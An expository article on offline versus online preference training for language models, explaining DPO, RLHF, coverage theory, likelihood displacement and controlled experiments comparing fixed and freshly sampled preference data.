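# Offline and Online Preference Supervision: Distribution Shift and Error Amplification in Alignment Training

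## Who writes the answers and who judges them

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model, in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between answers. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. It can follow a request, but some of its answers are still unhelpful, false or unsafe. Developers train on comparisons because most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody has a formula for a good answer.

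The comparisons may come from a fixed dataset compiled months earlier, often with answers and verdicts from a stronger proprietary model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or from answers that the model writes during training. A fixed dataset covers answers that the model gradually stops giving, and a model that learns from its own output can reinforce its own mistakes. Which problem is worse for a given model depends on details that the usual labels ("offline", "on-policy", "self-play") tend not to distinguish.

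### One prompt

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, illustrate preference training with a question about which places to visit in Paris. The model being trained, called the *policy*, is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. It samples two answers, one recommending Notre-Dame and the other advising the tourist to avoid Paris and go to the countryside. A *judge* compares them and prefers Notre-Dame. The two answers, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", form a *preference pair*, and the training step changes the policy's parameters so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Guo and colleagues repeated this process for thousands of steps, with 128 prompts at a time.

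In their set-up, the judge is another, larger language model, but it could equally be a person, a *reward model* (a model trained on earlier comparisons to score answers) or the policy itself. The policy also doesn't need to have written the two answers, since the same update formula applies to a stored pair from any source.

### From verdicts to a loss

The formula starts from a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

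$$\Pr(y_1\ \text{beats}\ y_2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to a prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. Their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, are values of $r(x,y)$, a hidden score for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, which the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. They also include a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

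To get a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, developers take a language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the verdicts they have collected. The policy then trains against that score:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

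The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the policy samples. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the *starting policy*, the model before preference training. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's. It averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers and is zero when the two distributions agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

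*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for accepting that drawback. The penalty keeps the answers varied and coherent, and coherence mattered in tasks where the labellers were rating only style. It also keeps the policy from producing answers unlike any the reward model has learned to score, for which a high score may be meaningless.

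Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

so the best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up every possible answer, which is hopeless. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which training makes as small as it can:

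$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ now holds complete preference pairs. The logarithm $h(y)$ is positive when an answer is more probable under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative when it is less probable. Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

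Before the first update, the policy equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the bracket equals $\log\tfrac12$, which corresponds to a 50% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used for DPO, that probability reaches 90% only once the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens (words or fragments of words), so modest changes at a hundred tokens can multiply to a factor this large. Even so, a policy can move far from its starting point while the pairs stay the same.

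The two formulas differ in one important subscript. The reward objective averages over $y\sim\pi_\theta$, answers generated by the current policy, while the DPO loss averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, whatever pairs it contains.

### From Atari games to self-rewarding models

Researchers worried about stale comparisons before they trained language models on preferences. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using comparisons of video clips a second or two long. Their method kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, and it did badly when they collected them all at the start instead. In Pong, an agent trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally forever.

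Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and tested the same choice. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 comparisons of the original model's samples worked as well as comparisons gathered throughout training. For summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback, in 64% of cases according to the results table and 71% according to the paper's introduction. The team warned that single training runs vary considerably. Continuing collection was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and the team often noticed careless labellers only after their bad labels had been used to train the reward model. As a compromise, they recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training on it, then collecting another batch from the improved policy.

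Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was later used to train GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. It requires four models in memory at once and constant sampling, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). DPO needed only two models and no sampling, and it could train on any file of preference pairs. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) soon provided such pairs. It collected 63,967 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 possible pairs, compared with 118,263 in Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data.

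With the training data now fixed, researchers began to reintroduce fresh answers from the policy. Late in 2023, Jing Xu and co-workers introduced iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers every round and an unchanging external reward model ranks them. Early in 2024, Guo and colleagues used a larger language model as the judge at every step, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the policy grade its own answers. For mathematics and code, developers have since turned to checks that don't depend on opinion, such as an answer key or a suite of tests.

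### Freshness, authorship and judgement

These methods vary in three respects that are independent in principle.

Preference training setups differ in whether the data stays fixed, whose answers it contains, and who judges those answers. *Offline training* uses preference pairs that were complete before training began, while *online training* keeps sampling and labelling new answers as the policy changes. *On-policy data* consists of answers from the current policy or a very recent version of it, while *off-policy data* comes from other models, from people, or from a much older version of the policy.

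Whether the answers are collected during training is easy to confuse with whether the model being trained wrote them. In the DPO paper's recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample two answers to every prompt from the reference policy, have people label them, and train on the resulting file. The training is offline because the file never changes. But the data is on-policy at the first step, because the policy is still identical to the model that wrote the answers. As Guo and colleagues point out, the data is no longer strictly on-policy after one update, and it becomes less so with every step.

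Training in batches makes the distinction between offline and online even less clear. Yuan and colleagues trained their second model on 3,964 pairs from the first and their third on 6,942 pairs from the second. Each round is offline training on answers that were on-policy when the round began, but the process is online across rounds. Researchers also define the terms differently. Guo and colleagues count a method as online only if the current policy writes the answers. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "on-policy" to describe where the answers come from and "online" to describe whether collection continues during training. This convention is more useful because a developer could ask a stronger model for new answers every week, which would be online training on off-policy data.

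*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how little the formula has to change between online and offline training. Both versions use the same loss, prompts and set of hyperparameters, but the offline version draws answers from a fixed dataset while the online version samples them from the current policy.

In practice, the choice of judge is limited. Online training produces thousands of new answers an hour, and people are too slow and too expensive to judge them, so it nearly always relies on a model. If that model is a reward model, training still depends indirectly on old data, because the reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons. It then has to score answers unlike those it learned from.

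Setting writers against judges gives a small map:

| Writer | Judge: stronger model | Judge: separate reward model | Judge: the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, often stronger | UltraFeedback with GPT-4's scores | UltraFeedback pairs with new labels from a reward model | Rare as a training method |
| The policy | Online AI feedback | RLHF; iterative DPO | Self-rewarding |

UltraFeedback's answers came from both strong and weak models. The pool included GPT-4 and Google's Bard, but also Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, which were weak even in 2023. In the version most people train on, the chosen answer is the one with the highest score and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three, so chosen answers tend to come from the strong models, but not always.

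Debates about "proprietary supervision versus self-play" usually compare the top left cell with the bottom right. This changes both the writer and the judge, and usually the freshness of the data. If self-rewarding does worse, the policy's answers may have been poor training material or its verdicts may have been wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which. The term "self-play" is also ambiguous, because it covers any training on comparisons that involve the policy's own answers, even when a far better model does the judging.

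Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) split UltraFeedback into three groups of 10,000 prompts by the strength of the models that wrote the answers, and kept GPT-4's judgments. The resulting policies performed about equally well, which suggests that the judge mattered more than the writers. But other models wrote the answers in all three groups, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy writes them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) addresses this by using PairRM, a model built to compare two answers, to label pairs written by the policy and relabel the UltraFeedback pairs, so that the judge is the same and only the writer differs.

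### Amplification, the gap and the shift

*Error amplification* happens when a model's mistakes grow because it is trained on its own outputs or judgements. Suppose a policy has wrongly learned that the Louvre opens on Tuesdays. If it writes this in an answer and then marks that answer as the better one, training makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. An outside judge who knows the opening hours would reject the claim, so training would not reinforce it.

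Whether a model can teach itself anything therefore depends on how much better it judges than it writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this *generation–verification gap* as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the same stream of answers after model $g$ has scored them and the scores have decided how much each one counts. For self-grading, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 55% of those it approves, the gap is 15 points. A round of training then gains at least the gap minus whatever the model loses in copying the filtered answers. The gap can also be zero or negative, and a model in that position has no useful signal to give itself.

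*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the policy now produces. Guo and colleagues distinguish an initial shift from a gradual one. The initial shift is present when training starts if another model wrote the data. Rafailov and colleagues reduce it by first fine-tuning the policy on the chosen answers, which brings the policy closer to the model that wrote them. The gradual shift develops as training changes the policy, even if the policy originally wrote all the answers itself.

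## Why a fixed set of comparisons stops fitting the model it trains

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs about trips to Paris, and 2% of the answers in them are day-by-day itineraries. If each pair holds two independent draws, about 392 pairs compare an itinerary with another kind of answer, and about 4 compare two itineraries (10,000 × 0.02²). The judge prefers itineraries, so the 392 pairs push the policy towards them, and after some training it writes one 60% of the time. By then, training needs to separate good itineraries from those that send the tourist to the Louvre on a Tuesday, when it is closed. The original data has only about 4 pairs that compare two itineraries, while another 10,000 pairs sampled from the current policy would contain about 3,600.

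Four comparisons give a poor estimate of how often one sort of itinerary beats another. The standard error is about 25 percentage points, while with 3,600 comparisons it is below one. The file is as accurate as before, but the policy now produces itineraries of a sort that the file barely covers. More passes over the data don't help, because they repeat the same four pairs.

### Coverage

The policy in this example writes itineraries 30 times as often as the file contains them. Since a useful pair needs two of them, the shortfall in pairs is 30², or 900. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, build their theory on the same ratio. If $\mu(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the writer of the data gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the data covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ when

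$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

When $C$ is small, answers that the policy gives often are not rare in the data. *Global coverage* means that one constant, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, works for every policy. *Partial coverage* means that a constant $C_\varepsilon$ works for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$. $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

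Global coverage is a strong condition because it must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same answer $y$. This means $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least $1/\mu(y\mid x)$ for every $y$, and so at least as large as the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, using a case with three possible answers. The reference policy, which also generates the data, sometimes produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as its estimate of the reward. Suppose this estimate is 0.01 too low for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so the error doesn't change it. But with $\beta=0.1$, the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ add up to $e^{-0.1}$, about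 90.5%, and the other 9.5% goes to $y_3$, which no judge has seen. Because the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the original objective is minus infinity.

The same freedom exists whenever the data leaves answers out. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one can scale down the probabilities that any policy minimising the DPO loss gives to all the answers in the data by a common factor, and spread the remaining probability over other answers in any way, without raising the loss.

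RLHF escapes this for two reasons. It computes the KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy, so if the policy starts to write $y_3$, then $y_3$ appears in the samples and incurs the penalty. Developers also clip or normalise reward scores, which keeps them within some limit $R'$. Together these facts keep the trained policy within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy, and only policies inside that radius need coverage. If $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers, the resulting policies fall short of the best one by at most

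$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)\qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)$$

This is a comparison of guarantees. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score. They also acknowledge that $C_\varepsilon$, though finite, can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. A real language model also gives every answer a nonzero probability, so the infinite penalty is an idealisation of a large finite one.

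The online method in this theorem samples new answers but collects no new preference labels, since its reward model is learned from the fixed dataset. That suggests a fix that needs no new labels. Song and colleagues propose one called HyPO, which runs DPO on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new answers from the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate as judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF on the summaries, so the KL penalty accounts for only part of the difference between DPO and RLHF.

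### What fresh verdicts add

In a second line of theory, the judge labels the new answers too. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study the simplest version of online DPO, which trains each round on a newly labelled batch of pairs from the current policy.

They describe each answer by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and consider policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_0\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Training has to find the parameters $\theta^*$ of the target policy $\pi^*$. Comparing two answers with identical features reveals nothing about $\theta^*$, so their definition of coverage concerns how much the features vary. If $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features over a policy's answers, the coverage of the target by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

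$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\cdot V(\pi)$$

In every direction in which the target's answers vary, then, the sampled answers must vary at least $1/C$ times as much.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among policies whose parameters are within distance $r$ of the target's. It equals 1 at $r = 0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$. This bound is about 22,000 at $r = 5$ but only 7.4 at $r = 1$, so a policy that gets closer to the target also becomes a much better source of data about it.

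An offline learner can't use this. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that for any method restricted to $n$ pairs from the starting policy, the worst-case error is at least on the order of $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, where $R$ bounds the starting distance. Their proof uses a target that spreads its probability almost evenly and a starting policy that hardly ever gives some of the answers, so the learner gets preference labels for those answers only when sampling happens to produce them. Halving the bound takes four times as many pairs, and the number of pairs needed to reach a given bound is proportional to $C(R)$.

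An online learner pays the same entry price, because its first batch also comes from the starting policy and has to contain about $C(R)$ pairs. After that the costs diverge. If the policy is at distance $r_k$ in round $k$, the next distance satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

With a large enough batch, each update lands in a region of better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative, which shortens the distance again. Kim, Yun and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need approximately

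$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,C(R)\qquad\qquad n_{\text{online}}\approx\max\!\Big(\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\cdot C(R),\ \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

For $R=5$, $C(R)=22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline learner needs 2.2 million pairs and the online learner about 86,000, leaving out constants. The online total still includes the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ term for statistical precision, but coverage no longer multiplies it. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ that term makes up most of the online total, and the figures become 220 million and 250,000. Under a slightly stronger condition on how fast coverage worsens with distance, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is bad, small ones in the middle, and a large one at the end for precision.

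The result depends on three strong assumptions. The judge's verdicts must follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true rewards, since a policy trained by a mistaken judge converges on the judge's preferences instead. Batches must exceed the threshold set by $C(R)$, because below it an update is not guaranteed to improve coverage. The parameters must also be able to express the target policy.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drop this last assumption. They consider infinite data, so there is no shortage of pairs. If the policy class doesn't contain the target but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF still finds the best available policy, while DPO may not. In some cases, online DPO does no better than offline DPO. If instead the reward model is the inadequate one, DPO does better than RLHF. They argue that the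 first case is more likely for models of equal size, because a policy has to predict the eventual reward token by token, while a reward model only scores finished answers. Fresh sampling fixes a lack of data, but some of the gap between the methods may have another cause.

The lower bound also assumes that the starting policy generated the pairs. Kim, Yun and colleagues remark that if a different language model generated them in advance, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead. A model that answers much as the target would may give a fixed dataset a coverage constant near 1, while one that answers very differently may leave out the distinctions the target depends on.

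With well-chosen fixed data, the number of comparisons needed can even stop depending on coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues design a sampler that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. That distribution is computed before training and spreads its answers to keep the largest uncertainty about any answer small. After one round, the fixed half has estimated the parameters well enough for the policy to have good coverage, and in the second round the policy's own half makes the estimate precise. Two rounds of about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs are enough, with no factor of $C(R)$. But computing the fixed distribution means solving an optimisation over the possible answers to every prompt, using known features, which is straightforward in the linear model but far from practical with a language model.

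The experiments use ordinary online DPO. On the Reddit summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained for five rounds on fresh pairs labelled by a larger reward model, while a second copy made five passes over the pairs from round one. Over five runs, the online policy kept improving, while the offline policy levelled off and then declined after its first pass. Both copies started with pairs written by the same policy and labelled by the same reward model, so neither factor explains the difference. However, the online policy trained on five times as many labelled pairs. Giving the offline policy a fixed set five times as large would have separated the effect of fresh answers from that of more answers.

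With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three online rounds. It was 41.3% after three offline passes. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2 against 55.5), and on the ARC science questions (65.6 against 64.5). The win rates are consistent with the theory, but the experiments didn't measure coverage or test the predicted rate.

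Even with fresh data, an online method still has to account for the starting policy. REBEL, an earlier online method, fits differences in reward directly and measures each round's change from the previous round's policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues point out that this counts the reward again every round, so after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(K\tilde r/\gamma)$, where $\tilde r$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ plays the role of $\beta$. As $K$ grows, the policy collapses onto the single highest-scoring answer. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and slipped to 42.9% by round five. A version that subtracts the reward already absorbed reached 44.1% and was still rising.

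### When the chosen answer loses probability too

Coverage describes what a learner could infer from the data. It leaves open what gradient descent does with a pair that the policy would hardly ever write. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

The factor with $\sigma$ is the pair's weight, which shrinks as the policy learns to separate the answers. The large bracket contains the upward and downward pushes.

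The downward push has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call *squeezing*. Suppose the policy has four possible next tokens, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, which it computes by exponentiating a raw score for each token and rescaling. A gradient step (of size 1, for illustration) that pushes down only the 1% token changes the probabilities to 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains and the two middle tokens lose, because the step raises the score of each token it doesn't push down in proportion to that token's current probability. If the step pushes down the 70% token instead, the probabilities become 60%, 28%, 11% and 1.2%, so every alternative gains.

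In a DPO update, the upward and downward pushes cancel this side effect at the token where the answers first differ. After that token, the answers have different contexts, so only the downward push acts on the rest of the rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland argue that off-policy pairs suffer most, since another model's rejected answer is likely to consist of tokens that already have low probability under the policy. In their experiments with off-policy DPO, the probability of every answer they tracked fell, including close variants of the chosen one. The lost probability went to whatever was already most likely under the policy, which may be a repeated stock phrase. Pairs generated by the policy itself eventually develop the same problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that training keeps lowering the probability of the rejected answer, so squeezing gets stronger the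 longer the same pair stays in use.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one's from 10% to 0.5%, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one rise tenfold, while 14.5 percentage points of probability move to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability *likelihood displacement*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test prompts as well as on the training data.

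Razin and colleagues reproduced a drop in the preferred answer's probability using only one prompt and one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. A language model scores a token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, and this training update moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, so the remaining direction can lie closer to "Yes" than to "No".

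For longer answers, the CHES score measures how similar the model's internal states are for the chosen and rejected answers. It equals $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$, where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of those states over the chosen and rejected answers. On subsets of UltraFeedback, training on pairs with high scores made the chosen answers less probable, while training on pairs with low scores made them more probable.

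The most worrying experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" used on-policy data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and was then trained on those pairs with DPO, with refusals labelled as better. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so the training pushed one refusal up and a very similar one down. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented this drop, as did training on pairs written by various other models and labelled by people. The off-policy pairs did better here because a refusal and a compliant answer are very different. Sampling from the policy reduces squeezing, but it also tends to produce pairs of similar answers, and that similarity causes displacement in a different way.

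Displacement can also be harmless, or even desirable. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features. The training comparisons covered only 50 of the answers and excluded the best one. Under DPO, the chosen answers lost probability while the best answer gained it, because the shared features let the model generalise to answers outside the data. When they removed the shared features, the unseen answers gained probability regardless of their quality. Where the lost probability goes therefore depends on how well the model generalises from the pairs. It is also unclear whether weakening the downward push would help, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found signs that this push contributes to DPO's advantage over plain imitation on unfamiliar data.

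### Answers the reference policy almost never gives

Some researchers go further and claim that DPO cannot learn such answers at all. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that if the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability close to zero, any policy that gives it a positive probability has a KL divergence approaching infinity, so DPO can "never" learn it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, repeat this argument and add that as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$ goes to zero, the log-ratio $h(y_w)$ goes to infinity, the weight in the DPO gradient goes to zero, and learning stops.

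Zhang and colleagues' gradient argument fails at the first step of training, when the policy is still a copy of the reference policy. The log-ratio is then zero for every answer, however rare, and the weight is exactly one half. The argument in effect sends the reference probability to zero while holding the policy's probability fixed, which can't happen while the two are equal.

Yang and colleagues give the initial weight as 0.5 and argue that it collapses after one update, before the answer has become likely enough to sample. This difficulty is real, but its severity depends on $\beta$ and on the answer's initial probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.1 only after the odds have grown 3.5 billion times, as calculated earlier. If all of that growth came from the chosen answer, one that started at a probability of $10^{-12}$ would by then have reached 0.35%, but one that started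 at $10^{-40}$ would still be far too unlikely to sample.

The KL argument has the same flaw. A language model's softmax gives no answer a probability of exactly zero, and the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Raising an answer's probability from $10^{-12}$ to 1% adds about 0.22 to the KL divergence, which at $\beta=0.1$ is a penalty of 0.02 points of reward. Under the best policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, a rare answer becomes more likely than the usual answers if its reward exceeds theirs by more than about $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the same $\beta$, that threshold is 2.8 points for a probability of $10^{-12}$ and 9.2 for $10^{-40}$. The supposed confinement is also a property of the best solution to the KL-penalised objective, and DPO doesn't enforce it on answers outside its data. In the three-answer example above, DPO puts probability on an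 answer that the reference policy never gives.

Yang and colleagues also write that the problem affects only DPO, since online RLHF samples its answers from the policy. But a fixed dataset has the advantage for rare answers, because it can include them from the start. A policy that gives an answer with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would have to generate about a trillion answers before that one reached the judge.

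Their remedy doesn't depend on the faulty argument. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, correct the mistakes in the policy's image descriptions. They then fine-tuned the policy on the corrected versions and ran DPO with the fine-tuned model as the reference. With 4,800 examples, this reduced invented details more than the best earlier method had with 16,000. Fine-tuning makes the corrections more probable before DPO begins, but it also teaches the policy those corrections directly, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from bringing the data closer to the policy.

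## What controlled comparisons of fixed and fresh answers found

A fair test of fresh answers has to keep everything else equal. If the online policy's judge learned from better data, for example, it is hard to tell how much of the policy's success came from sampling. In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a large set of experiments in which the online and offline policies learned from the same preference pairs. Their models were small for the time, but the results raised a puzzle that researchers still debate.

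### Two routes from the same pairs

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets of comparisons: summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human labellers and used it to relabel the pairs. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller "proxy" preference model on the same pairs and used it to compare new answers as the policy generated them. Finally, they used the golden model to measure how often each policy's answers beat those of a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts. The scores therefore measure agreement with a simulated labeller, and people might have judged the answers differently.

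Both policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with IPO. This method is related to DPO, but it pulls the difference $h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ towards a fixed target, whereas DPO always rewards a larger difference. Tang and colleagues gave the offline policy an advantage by trying several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for it, while running the online policy with a single setting.

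The study compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, treating that divergence as a budget. As it grew, online and offline policies both improved and then got worse, because each was fitting an imperfect substitute for the golden model's preferences. At the same divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpful answers than for the other two datasets. The budget does not include computation, and online training requires more of it.

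### Five explanations for the gap

One possible explanation for the advantage of online training is that the policy sees a wider range of answers. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them, and training a new policy on the resulting file. In the original order, the file would reproduce the online run exactly. In shuffled order, it did little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavy shuffling did. So a pair seems most useful around the time the policy would write similar answers, though it can be slightly out of date. The coverage theorems alone can't explain this, since they depend on what a file contains, regardless of order.

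Tang and colleagues also tested whether the offline answers were not good enough. They had the fully trained online policy write both answers to every prompt and the golden model label them. Offline training on these high-quality answers produced a policy only slightly better than the starting policy and far worse than the one that had written the answers. This is probably because the labels only distinguish one good answer from another, which is little help to a policy that rarely writes either.

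The third explanation concerned accuracy. One can use a policy as a judge by checking which of two answers has gained more probability relative to the starting policy. By this measure, offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while the proxy reached 70–90%. The online policies ranked slightly fewer than half of the pairs correctly but still wrote better answers than the offline policies. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way an online policy learns to separate the answers it currently writes and then starts writing different ones.

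They also replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the chosen answer. The gap between offline and online training remained on two datasets and disappeared on Chatbot Arena, but with this loss the shuffled file did about as well as online training. This suggests that the timing of a pair matters mainly when training also lowers the probability of the rejected answer. That would fit the squeezing effect described earlier, because a rejected answer from a different stage of training may already be improbable.

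Finally, they increased the policy's size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters while keeping the same proxy. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly, and it was unclear whether it would ever close. On two of three tasks, policies trained on the shuffled file caught up with online training faster than those trained on the ordinary offline data.

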